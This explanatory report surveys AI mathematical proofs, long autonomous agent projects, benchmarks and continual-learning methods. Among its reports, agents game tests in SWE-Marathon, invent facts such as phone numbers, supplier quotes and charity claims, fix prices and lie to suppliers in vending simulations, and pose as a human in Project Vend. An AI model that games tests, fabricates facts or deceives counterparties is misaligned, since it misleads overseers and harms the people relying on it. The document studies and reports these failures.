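A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft of another proof appeared online. Its author, Alessandro Maria Masullo, had worked on the problem for nearly 12 years, since the first year of his doctorate at Stanford, and had used no AI. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that his former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been reading the manuscript for months and sending comments. They planned to work on it for another year and then have more specialists read it before anyone announced a result.

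Alpöge's announcement ended that plan. Conrad said that if they kept quiet, people would come to believe that human creativity required AI. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford professor who had examined Masullo's thesis, posted the draft on his blog and asked other mathematicians to check it.

About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models. He gave no details and did not say whether the overall strategy was sound. The draft presents a formula that relates the position of the zeros to arithmetic data, and its introduction sketches how the hypothesis would follow. But on page 522 Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about the zeros. Two days after the release, the reported problems were still unresolved, and Masullo says the draft is far from ready.

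Alpöge's six weeks are hard to compare with Masullo's 12 years because Alpöge had been preparing for much longer than six weeks. When he graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told a Turkish broadcaster that his dream was to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and he had been learning the mathematics he might need since he was a student. Masullo was also attempting a broader proof, for a family of functions that includes all the ones Alpöge covered. Masullo has no finished proof, so nobody knows how long the human route would have taken or whether it works.

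The two projects differ more clearly in how people checked them. Conrad spent months on a manuscript that only a few specialists could follow, while strangers using AI models found problems in it within a working day.

### A prize problem in a week

Alpöge's part in the Riemann proof makes it hard to judge from that proof what an AI system can do without a specialist's guidance. A result that OpenAI announced in September 2026 is better evidence of this.

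The result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed. On August 31 Alpöge posted a cryptic message that people at OpenAI took to mean that Anthropic had solved a problem of similar importance. The next day OpenAI set a powerful model to work on several mathematical problems, with millions of dollars of computing. A week later it announced that its agents had solved a version of the problem in which a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid. The official wording of the prize problem allows such a force. OpenAI had fully formalized its results in Lean, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science.

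ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* gives a reported cost of $15 million for the week-long effort, which used 10,000 AI systems in parallel. If they all ran for the whole week, they worked about 1.7 million hours, as many as 840 people work in a year, at about $9 an hour. Agents also work faster than people, so the equivalent in human labor could be even larger, though much of the work surely went into failed attempts.

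The agents seem to have worked largely on their own once they had the problem, and OpenAI names no human authors on the mathematical papers it has released since May. But people chose the problem, and the rumor about Anthropic gave them reason to think it could be solved. Knowing that a proof exists makes it reasonable to spend $15 million looking for one.

The rumor had some basis. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem for a year, following a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had begun. On the day OpenAI announced its result, Buckmaster released three related results with Lean-checked proofs, but he held back a fourth because Lean hadn't finished checking it. A bitter dispute over credit followed. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a stronger result than OpenAI's, in which the fluid breaks down with no external force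 acting on it. Hindustan Times noted that they had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

### What the machines did and what people supplied

Knowledge was the requirement of years-long work that the AI systems most clearly met. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann proof contained basically all the number theory of the last 50 years, from every branch. Wiles needed a colleague to tell him about one new method and happened to find a crucial trick in someone else's paper. Claude had much of the literature available from the start and could try combinations that no single specialist would know enough to consider. In October, OpenAI had already proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the full one. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that proof used ideas that people had toyed with but perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity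 to put together.

The systems also had no predetermined route to a proof. Simon pointed out that nobody can list in advance what a stuck mathematician might draw on, and that applies to both the Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs. Lean can confirm that an intermediate statement is true, but not that it will be useful, so a system has to judge which true statements to pursue. Claude's choice of √X lifts is a good example, because its value became clear only when the rest of the argument was in place.

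This judgment is much harder to assess. Because Lean can identify the attempt that works, a system that chooses well one time in a thousand will still find the proof if it gets several thousand tries. Researchers would need the logs of the failed attempts to tell whether a success came from good judgment or from many tries. Anthropic has published an account of its summer runs, but there is no similar account for the Riemann proof.

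Because of speed and scale, the companies didn't need anyone to stay motivated for seven years, as Wiles did, or to remember an approach that had failed three years earlier. Deciding when to give up also matters less, since a failed run costs only money. In an interview quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), Tao contrasted Wiles's seven years alone with an "industrial era" of large-scale mathematics. On that view, the AI systems have made Wiles's persistence unnecessary for problems of this kind, rather than acquired it themselves.

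People posed all of the problems and worked out over many decades why they were worth solving. They also built Lean and Mathlib, without which nobody could have trusted a proof of 17 million lines. Alpöge also chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis. People are doing much of the work of understanding the proofs, too. Tao argues that mathematicians should give less credit for being the first to prove something and more for what he calls "proof digestion", which includes explaining results and finding the right proof to replace the first one.

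### Will the skill spread?

Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about dangerous AI for decades, as saying that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including improving AI. Yudkowsky also thinks skeptics can no longer say that AI is just solving famous problems that happen to be easy for it, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the result that would be a warning sign.

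This prediction covers only work with a definite test. Extending it to a research program in biology assumes that what the systems learned in mathematics also applies to work without such a test. There is a reasonable case that it does, because choosing a promising approach, noticing that it has stalled and borrowing an idea from another field are useful in any kind of research, and the systems now do all of these well enough to solve problems that the best mathematicians could not.

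Understanding AI raises the opposite possibility, that the intelligence needed to solve the Riemann hypothesis doesn't carry over far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and programming. AI models might then solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. On this reading, the systems succeed because Lean can check their proofs, which lets them fail many times with little consequence. Hindustan Times notes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. Each experiment a biologist runs takes weeks and costs money, so a success rate of one good idea in a thousand is far too low.

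The Riemann proof is some evidence for this narrower reading. Claude could produce 17 million lines of correct proof, which a computer can check, but it couldn't explain them in a form that people could read, and no computer can check for that. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Alpöge has said he didn't expect a readable proof and let it grow long for fun. Once people at Anthropic asked for a shorter proof, they and Claude produced one in days, but that also fits the narrower reading because length is easy to measure.

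Mathematicians may soon have better evidence of whether Claude's training on checkable work has given it a wider ability. Many had assumed that proving the Riemann hypothesis would require a new theory, meaning new concepts that explain why a whole class of statements is true. No program can test whether a concept is good, so if Claude invented such concepts while pursuing a checkable goal, its training has produced a skill that goes beyond checkable work. The case for a wider ability is weaker if the proof only combines existing techniques on an enormous scale.

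James Maynard of Oxford thinks it's too early to say which is true. Tao gave a harsh early verdict in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, comparing the proof to strip-mining and saying that mathematicians have learned "almost nothing mathematically" from it. A good concept usually helps with other problems too, and there is one early sign of that. On November 29, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to more families of zeta functions. Its Lean code assumes three results from other papers, and people still have to confirm that the code states them correctly.

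## Software projects, businesses and other open-ended runs

Lean could confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis however Alpöge and Claude found it. In other projects, people have given agents a large or vague goal with a much weaker check, or none, and left them to work for days, weeks or months. One team of agents wrote a compiler, others managed shops, and another group tried to raise money for charity. Most of these projects ran only once, so they are better evidence of what agents can do than of how often they do it.

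### Why researchers study single long runs

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue that benchmark scores can overstate or understate what AI systems can do. A high score may come from training on similar tasks and not carry over to other work. An agent may also score low on a job it is able to do because it gets stuck on a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to block software) or runs out of a small budget.

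Their alternative is the "open-world evaluation", in which researchers give an agent one long task, usually in a real setting, and spend as much as it needs. A person may remove obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Afterwards, the researchers read the record of the agent's actions. They want to find the limit of what agents can do, because an ability shown once under good conditions may soon be common.

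In the group's first test, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of where some login details were. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on development and nearly all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through, the agent cut the cost of checking from $35 an hour to $3 without being asked. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form, which a pass-or-fail score would not have shown.

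A single run can't show how often an agent would succeed. By the usual 5% standard, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such runs can't rank models, since two runs of the same model may differ more than two models do. When people step in, it also becomes hard to tell how much of the result is the agent's own. Few experimenters set a person the same task under the same conditions, and often they alone write up what happened. The group's survey of ten runs includes these five:

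| Run | Length | Role of people | Cost | Result | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude playing a Pokémon game | Weeks | Setup only | Undisclosed | Won battles and advanced the story | Stuck at one point for about 80 hours, while most children finish the game in about 25 |
| A design tool written with OpenAI's Codex | 25 hours | Setup only | About $200 | 35,000 lines of code | No independent review |
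| A copy of the web framework Next.js | About a week | Worked with the agent | About $1,100 | Covered 94% of the original's functions | Relied heavily on existing tests and components |
| A web browser by the company Cursor | One week | Setup only | $10,000 to $50,000 | Displayed simple websites | Far from a finished product |
| Tuning the training of a small language model | Two days | Worked with the agent | Under $100 | Cut training time by 11% | Small gains, with no way to reason about why a change worked |

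### A compiler and a browser

The best-documented software project is a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote one from scratch in early 2026. He wanted it to be able to compile Linux, an operating system with a very large and demanding core, or kernel. The agents worked for two weeks without internet access, in nearly 2,000 sessions, and produced 100,000 lines of code at a computing cost of just under $20,000.

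Each agent ran in an endless loop of sessions, and each new session began with no memory of the last one, only the notes and code in the shared files. Most agents picked the next obvious problem themselves, but Carlini gave others special jobs, such as merging duplicate code or criticizing the design. An agent claimed a task by writing a small file with the task's name. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another.

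Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests, because an unsupervised agent will solve whatever problem the tests define, even if it's the wrong one. He watched for common mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. When agents began breaking old features each time they added new ones, he set up automatic checks to block such changes. He also added an option to run only 1% or 10% of the tests, since the agents couldn't keep track of time and would otherwise spend hours on testing.

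This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix, since each agent could take a different one. Linux was a single huge task. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's repairs. Carlini solved this with GCC, a widely used compiler that he could trust:

1. A script compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, chosen at random, and the rest with Claude's compiler.
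2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in Claude's share of the files.
3. If it failed, the script compiled some of Claude's share again with GCC, to narrow down where the fault was.
4. Because each agent had a different random share, each found different bugs to fix.

The finished compiler could build a working version of Linux for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard test suites. An earlier Claude model, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't build any large real project. The Opus 4 models before it could barely produce a working compiler.

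The weaknesses were mostly in things the tests didn't measure. Programs built with the compiler ran more slowly than those built with GCC, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. The agents couldn't make the code small enough for one early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs, so their compiler uses GCC for that step. Kapoor and colleagues cite the first complaint in the project's public issue tracker, titled "Hello world does not compile", which refers to the simplest program that beginners write. Chris Lattner, who has built several major compilers and programming languages, was generally impressed with the code. Willison (2026) highlights Lattner's point that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates the writing of code.

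By the end, new features and fixes frequently broke something that had worked, and Carlini tried hard to fix the remaining limitations with little success. Simon's architect has the same problem when a decision about heating spoils the floor plan. The agents could handle the interactions among 100,000 lines of code only while a test exposed each one.

Cursor's browser was larger, at over a million lines, and hundreds of agents running GPT-5.2 wrote it in a week. When all the agents had equal standing, only two or three did effective work at any time. Cursor then reorganized them into a hierarchy.

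Both projects had fairly clear goals. Decades of earlier work had settled what a C compiler should do, and Carlini had ready-made test suites and a finished compiler to compare against. The compiler project therefore shows that agents can keep a long project going when a person supplies the judgment in advance as tests.

### Twenty large software projects

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, repeats projects of this size often enough to give success rates. The researchers estimate that each of its 20 tasks would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. The tasks include copying the workplace chat app Slack, translating a large program into another language, and writing a C compiler. A single agent works on each task without human help, with a time limit of two to ten hours. It can see some tests as it works, but others stay hidden until the end, and it gets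 credit only if it meets every requirement. The researchers tried 13 combinations of model and scaffold five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs.

No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs, which is roughly what METR's curve predicts. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the example curve used earlier gives a 31% chance of success on a 40-hour task and about 9% on a 400-hour one. The agreement is loose because the people who wrote SWE-Marathon's tasks estimated the hours.

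Desai and colleagues had an AI model classify 526 failed runs on about half of the tasks:

| Main reason for failure | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The submitted code didn't work | 42% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31% |
| The agent tried to cheat the tests | 15% |
| The agent stopped too soon | 8% |
| The agent checked its own work poorly | 4% |

The last row understates the problem of inadequate checking. In 524 of the 526 runs, there were signs that the agent could have found the fault with better testing before submitting the work.

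If the largest tasks had the longest time limits, an agent had to work 20 to 40 times as fast as an expert, without being told how long it had. But agents that processed more text didn't succeed more often. Among attempts at the same task, the fifth that processed the least text succeeded 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that processed the most. Some agents got stuck repeating themselves, and one made the same request to a tool 877 times in a row. With Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, the success rate was 42% in the runs with the least repetition and 3% in those with the most. Repetition may be more a symptom of being stuck than a cause of failure, though it also uses up time.

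Agents took at least one step toward cheating in 13.8% of all runs, and in 10.2% they submitted work that contained a way around the tests. The benchmark's defenses caught every case the researchers identified. GPT-5.5 submitted such work in 26% of its runs, compared with 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Real projects also continue after the first version is finished. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark released in November, gives an agent a series of large requests on one piece of software, with several hours for each. The agent starts each request from its own earlier code, so a poor design choice in the first request makes later requests harder.

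### A shop run by Claude

In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small automated store in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the aim was to see whether a model could manage a real business. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack. Its instructions, which Willison quotes, were to make a profit, and they included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

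The AI running the shop lost money. Anthropic says employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes, a heavy novelty item, at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. For the second phase, the partners moved to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, in three locations. A summary of *Project Vend* lists other changes, including better records of customers and stock, an agent acting as chief executive and another that designed merchandise. Kapoor and colleagues note that the shop then began to make a weekly profit. Because so many things changed at once, the improvement can't be attributed to the newer models alone.

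The improved agent could still be fooled. Reporters at the Wall Street Journal got a version that started with $1,000 to give away its stock, and Futurism reports that it also bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Human shopkeepers also have to deal with people who want something for nothing, and most learn to refuse them, although office staff playing tricks on a machine are unusual customers.

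In April 2026 Andon Labs gave Luna, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, a real shop to run. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company provided a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month, a $100,000 budget, a company credit card, and the instruction to run a retail business. Luna chose the stock, hired painters, and interviewed and hired two employees, who do the physical work for $22 to $24 an hour. SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that people signed the lease and helped with permits. The employees legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay.

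Luna's mistakes began on the opening weekend, when it failed to schedule any staff, though it persuaded an employee to come in at the last minute. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that later scheduling errors closed the shop for several days. Luna also kept ordering candles, and it bought 1,000 paper toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then put them up for sale.

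The shop soon lost about $13,000, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays Bloomberg. Luna calculated that it needed to earn about $500 a day to break even. This figure is sensible if it means income after paying for the goods, since rent is $250 a day and one employee's wages are about $184 for eight hours. Luna could therefore work out how much the shop needed to earn, but it stocked the shop with things that few people wanted. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) pointed to a report by the news site SFGATE, whose visitor found no customers, nothing useful to buy and a business losing money fast.

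This is the closest anyone has come to testing an agent on the shopkeeper's problem, and the results are poor. They are also hard to interpret, because a new shop with that rent might lose money in its first months under a human manager too, and Andon Labs has no comparable human-run shop. Its founders never expected much profit. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports better results from a café in Stockholm run by another agent, but it dates from two weeks after the start, too soon to tell whether the café did well because of good management or because people were curious about a café run by AI.

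### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench 2, which allows repeated trials. An agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, bargains with suppliers (some of them dishonest), and handles late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs.

In February 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, finished with about $8,000. By September, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* listed GPT-6 Astra first with $15,515, nearly double the February result, and Claude Opus 5 second with $11,182. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's result. That figure isn't an average of what real people earned, and an ordinary person might well do worse.

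These agents no longer lose track of the business over a simulated year, an advance on the first office shop. But the simulation leaves out much of what went wrong in San Francisco, such as scheduling staff and judging whether people in the neighborhood want candles. A vending machine also has a fixed location and a known set of customers, so an agent has less to decide.

Some agents earned money in ways that an owner might not accept. In a version of the test where several agents compete, they can email one another under false names. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Opus 5 invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers, and it broke 11 agreements with its rivals, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for the Chinese model Kimi K3.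 TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across six runs. Opus 5 recognized that fixing prices could break US antitrust law but later proposed similar schemes.

The instructions tell agents to maximize their balance, so this behavior partly reflects the goal they received. But someone who asks a manager to make as much money as possible usually doesn't mention that lying to suppliers is off limits, and a good manager understands that it is. Cheating also wasn't necessary for success. In an earlier round of the competition, GPT-5.5 refunded every customer and made more money than Claude Opus 4.7, which paid no refunds.

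### The AI Village

The organization AI Digest gives its agents much vaguer goals. In its AI Village, each agent has its own computer, internet access and email, and all share a group chat. From April to December 2025, AI Digest assigned 16 goals to 19 models, with 20 to 80 hours for each goal. At first four agents worked two hours a day, and by the end of the year about ten worked four or five hours a day. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost at around $50,000 a year.

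| Goal | Result | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Raise money for charity | About $2,000 | People advised the agents in the chat |
| Hold an event | 23 people came to a reading in a San Francisco park | People advised the agents in the chat |
| Sell merchandise | About $200 in sales | Organizers closed the chat to people midway |
| Design and run an experiment | 39 participants, but no control group | Organizers stepped in over misleading claims about payment |
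| Build an audience for a blog | 98 subscribers in a week for the best blog | Viewers of the project were often the readers |

These are small results for so many hours, but the agents had to work out for themselves how to reach each goal. The models improved a great deal over the year. OpenAI's o3 regularly dropped its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets and made up things it needed, such as a phone or a budget. For two weeks, Gemini 2.5 Pro mistook its own misplaced clicks for a sign that it was trapped, and it published a plea for help. Models that arrived late in the year, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly stayed on task and kept going after setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and finished 18 exhibits for an online museum while the older model finished eight.

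In 2026 the organizers repeated the fundraiser with newer models for a similar number of hours. The agents made several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, and raised $510, about a quarter of the earlier amount. According to AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026), they raised less mainly because fewer people were watching, nobody could help in the chat, and a charity drive run by AI was no longer a novelty. The agents also promoted the fundraiser mostly to other AI agents, which don't donate.

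The repeat shows how single runs can mislead, since someone who saw only the two totals would conclude that agents had got worse. It also suggests that much of the original $2,000 came from the people in the chat. But the later agents chose their own audience. They could produce far more material than their predecessors, but didn't see that they were showing it to the wrong readers.

### Open research questions

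Narayanan's group examines agents' judgment more closely by giving them the question behind an unpublished paper and having the researchers who wrote the paper grade the work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports the first two tests, which gave agents six days for each question. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

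According to the graders and the records, the agents failed repeatedly in five ways. They misjudged how good research has to be before it is worth publishing. When their research design proved flawed, they responded without much imagination. They were bad at backing out of dead ends, kept poor track of their time and money, and drifted away from their instructions. The first three failures involve skills that people also need for long projects, as Wiles did when he dropped one method and took up another.

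With only two papers, this is early evidence. But the agents finished the engineering and stalled on the research, which matches what OpenAI's researchers said about their agents. Unlike those researchers, the graders here had not worked alongside the agents they judged.

### Agents in groups

Many of these projects used several agents, which can spread one another's errors. In the AI Village, o3 once claimed to have a list of 93 contacts for an event. The list didn't exist, but the other agents agreed that it did, and all of them lost more than eight hours to it. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how one agent writes down a false belief and others base decisions on it. When the organizers gave a few of the goals to a single agent, it usually did about as well as the whole group.

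*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested this more carefully. The researchers asked either one agent or a team of a manager and eight programmers to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient under $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

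To save money, teams usually sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 5 for the older Opus 4.1. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. So the gap between teams and single agents doesn't reliably grow or shrink as models get more capable.

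Teams did worse on the sepsis task mainly because no agent acted as if it were responsible for the whole program. Each programmer had one part. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix this when they did notice. Once the researchers accounted for these three behaviors, the average gap across models fell from 24 points to 4. The same explanation worked less well for the news task.

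Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with the power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down what "safe" meant before dividing up the work. Carlini's 16 agents had no such leader, but their shared tests served a similar purpose because any agent could see when the whole compiler failed. Agents can split up work easily enough, but someone or something still has to check the whole, which qualifies Cotra's suggestion that agents could finish projects of any length by splitting them up.

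### Failures that have faded and failures that recur

In early 2025, agents often lost track of their task within minutes or hours, but this has become much less common. Newer agents continued to make progress on a compiler project for two weeks and kept a simulated business solvent for a year, and late-2025 models in the AI Village rarely gave up or abandoned their goal. Newer agents also recover better from small obstacles. For example, the app-building agent found another way to reach its account.

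Invented facts have been a more persistent problem. Claude agents in the Village tried to send about 300 emails, most containing made-up claims about charity partnerships or a game's success. Much newer models invented the phone number in Apple's form and the supplier quotes in the vending simulation. Honesty hasn't improved steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deceptive tactics by that model, which also earned less than its predecessor. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the next model was again lying to suppliers, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

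In nearly every setting, agents check their finished work poorly and tend to run out of useful ideas. Examples of poor checking include the app's dead switch and the faults that SWE-Marathon's agents could have found before submitting. The AI Village's organizers noticed that agents often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. In 2026, GPT-5.4 filled its time by repeatedly searching the Village's history, and Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on a small blogging site for agents.

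The failures that faded are probably the easier ones to train away, because an agent that gives up or works on the wrong thing soon fails at its task. The remaining failures can go unnoticed for longer. An invented phone number causes no trouble if Apple never calls it, and a shop full of candles looks fine until the end of the month. Except for GPT-6 Astra's result in the vending simulation, all of this evidence comes from models released before September 2026, and nobody has yet reported how the newest models would run Luna's shop.

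## Learning and remembering over months of work

A person who had run Luna's shop for six months would probably have learned to stop ordering candles. An agent with fixed weights can benefit from such experience only through what its scaffold saves and returns to it. Developers have several methods for saving and returning experience, and in 2026 researchers began to measure how well they work. So far, experience helps agents somewhat, mostly by giving them a faster start, but often doesn't change the quality of their final work. The tests covered hours of work, so they provide only indirect evidence about months.

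### One fact over three months

Suppose an agent spends three months testing whether various compounds make cells grow faster, using a machine that measures growth. In week one, it measures the same reference sample repeatedly and discovers that the machine reads about 8% too high for the first 20 minutes after it is switched on. In week nine, one compound seems to raise growth by 7%, based on readings taken early in the morning. If the agent remembers the error it found in week one, it will check when the machine was switched on; otherwise, it may report that the compound works.

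The agent could also have learned a skill in week one, which is to recognize a drifting machine and spend a few minutes checking it with a reference sample, since that can save weeks of work. This skill would help if a different machine failed in a different way in week ten. Then, in week eleven, a technician replaces a lamp and the fault disappears. If the agent still relies on the old fact, it will throw away good readings.

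To put numbers on this, suppose the agent produces two million tokens of text a week and its context window holds one million.

### Keeping a record

The simplest method is to make the context window longer and keep everything in it. The whole project would come to 26 million tokens and take more than eight terabytes of working memory at the rate Patel gives for Llama 3 70B. If it all fits, the exact measurements from week one are still available. But the model has to find one passage among millions of tokens, and the record also contains the model's old mistakes, which can lead to new ones. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call this a "capability contortion" because developers use a strength (room for a lot of text) to cover for a weakness (no lasting memory). They expect the method to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

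Many scaffolds summarize instead. When the window is nearly full, the model condenses the older text, and the scaffold replaces that text with the summary. Between week one and week nine, our agent would do this about 16 times. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping the fact about the machine, the chance of the fact surviving all 16 would be 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. Real summaries aren't independent, since a fact that the model once marks as important will probably stay. But the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what will matter, and in week two a machine's quirk may look like a minor detail. A summary can also turn the finding into something like "machine checked in week one", which is nearly the opposite of what the agent found.

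An agent can also write notes to a file and read them when it starts a new session. A good note would give the size of the fault, the evidence for it, the date and what to do about it. Notes keep exact figures, people can read and correct them, and a different model can use them later. In *ContinualSkillBench* (2026), agents work through streams of 100 subtasks and can revise a store of written skills after each one. But a file contains only what the agent chose to write down, and it helps only if the agent reads it and recognizes that it applies.

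Turning the fact into code is safer, because a short script that discards the first 20 minutes of readings works even if nobody remembers why it exists. The tests in Carlini's compiler project did much the same for each new session. The drawback is that the script still discards those readings in week eleven, by which time they are good.

Retrieval keeps the full record outside the context window and brings back small parts of it:

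1. The scaffold cuts the record into passages and stores them in a database.
2. It turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When the agent begins a new step, the scaffold turns the current request into numbers in the same way.
4. It finds the stored passages with the closest numbers, perhaps ten of them, and adds them to the context.

The database keeps every passage, but the agent may never see the one it needs. In week nine the agent is working on a compound and cell growth, so the scaffold will mostly retrieve passages about those topics. To find the passage about the machine, the agent would already have to treat the machine as a possible cause.

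### Changing the weights

Developers can instead train the model on the record of its own work, so that what it learned goes into its weights. The agent might then treat early-morning readings as unreliable without looking anything up, much as an experienced technician would. Training could also make it quicker to check other machines for similar problems, which a note about one lamp wouldn't do. But training changes the weights that hold the model's other skills, so it could also weaken those skills.

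A model with only two weights, u and v, shows how this goes wrong. Its output for the inputs x and y is ux + vy.

1. The model has learned an old task, which requires an output of 2 for the inputs 1 and 1. The weights u = 1 and v = 1 achieve this.
2. A new task requires an output of 3 for the inputs 1 and 0. The model's output is 1, which is too low.
3. Training changes the weights that contributed to the error. Because y is zero, only u contributed, and training raises it to 3.
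4. The new task now works. On the old task, however, the output is 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

The weights u = 3 and v = −1 would have worked for both tasks. Training on both tasks together reaches these weights, but training on the new task alone never does, because nothing in that task causes v to change.

Language models have billions of weights, but each skill depends on many of them and each weight serves many skills, so training a model on a new skill can damage old ones. Researchers described this problem in 1989 as "catastrophic interference", according to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026). Later researchers tried mixing old examples into the new training, discouraging changes to weights that matter for old skills, and adding new weights while leaving the old ones unchanged.

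Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, describe a method from Google that combines several of these ideas. Some parts of the model change quickly and others slowly, an arrangement that Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, had proposed as a way to reduce forgetting. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains the steps:

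1. While the model is in use, its fast-changing parts hold new information, much as a context window does.
2. The model then stops taking input. The method activates small, unused sets of weights and trains them to reproduce what the fast parts held, so that new knowledge doesn't overwrite old knowledge.
3. It clears the fast parts so that they can hold something else.
4. The model generates practice examples that mix different subjects, and trains on the most useful ones.

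In one test, a model learned to translate several unfamiliar languages one after another. It forgot the earlier languages with ordinary training but lost almost nothing with the sleep method. Lee, McLeish and colleagues published a different method in a paper also called *Language Models Need Sleep*. Their model makes several passes over its recent context, stores the result in fast-changing weights and then clears the context. Their tests included controlled synthetic tasks.

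Both methods reduce the loss of old knowledge, but training can be less reliable for exact details. Researchers at Georgia Tech wrote 41 scenarios of invented events set between 2030 and 2035, such as a typhoon striking Japan, so that no model could already know them. Their Synapse method has another language model write news articles and questions about the events, and then trains a model on them. Inc. Russia reports that Google's Gemma 3 answered 79% of questions correctly after this training, compared with 54% using one of the best alternative methods. But the trained models were sometimes worse at exact numbers, such as a storm's wind speed, and looking those up in a database worked better. This suggests that the agent with the faulty machine should learn the general suspicion through training and keep the figures of 8% and 20 minutes in a note.

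Improvements also have to add up over many updates. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a mid-sized open model that edited its own weights and raised its score on a set of math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. But each session began from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that damaged them. Nobody has yet shown a model that updates its weights throughout a three-month job and is clearly better at the job by the end.

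### Two warnings from 2025

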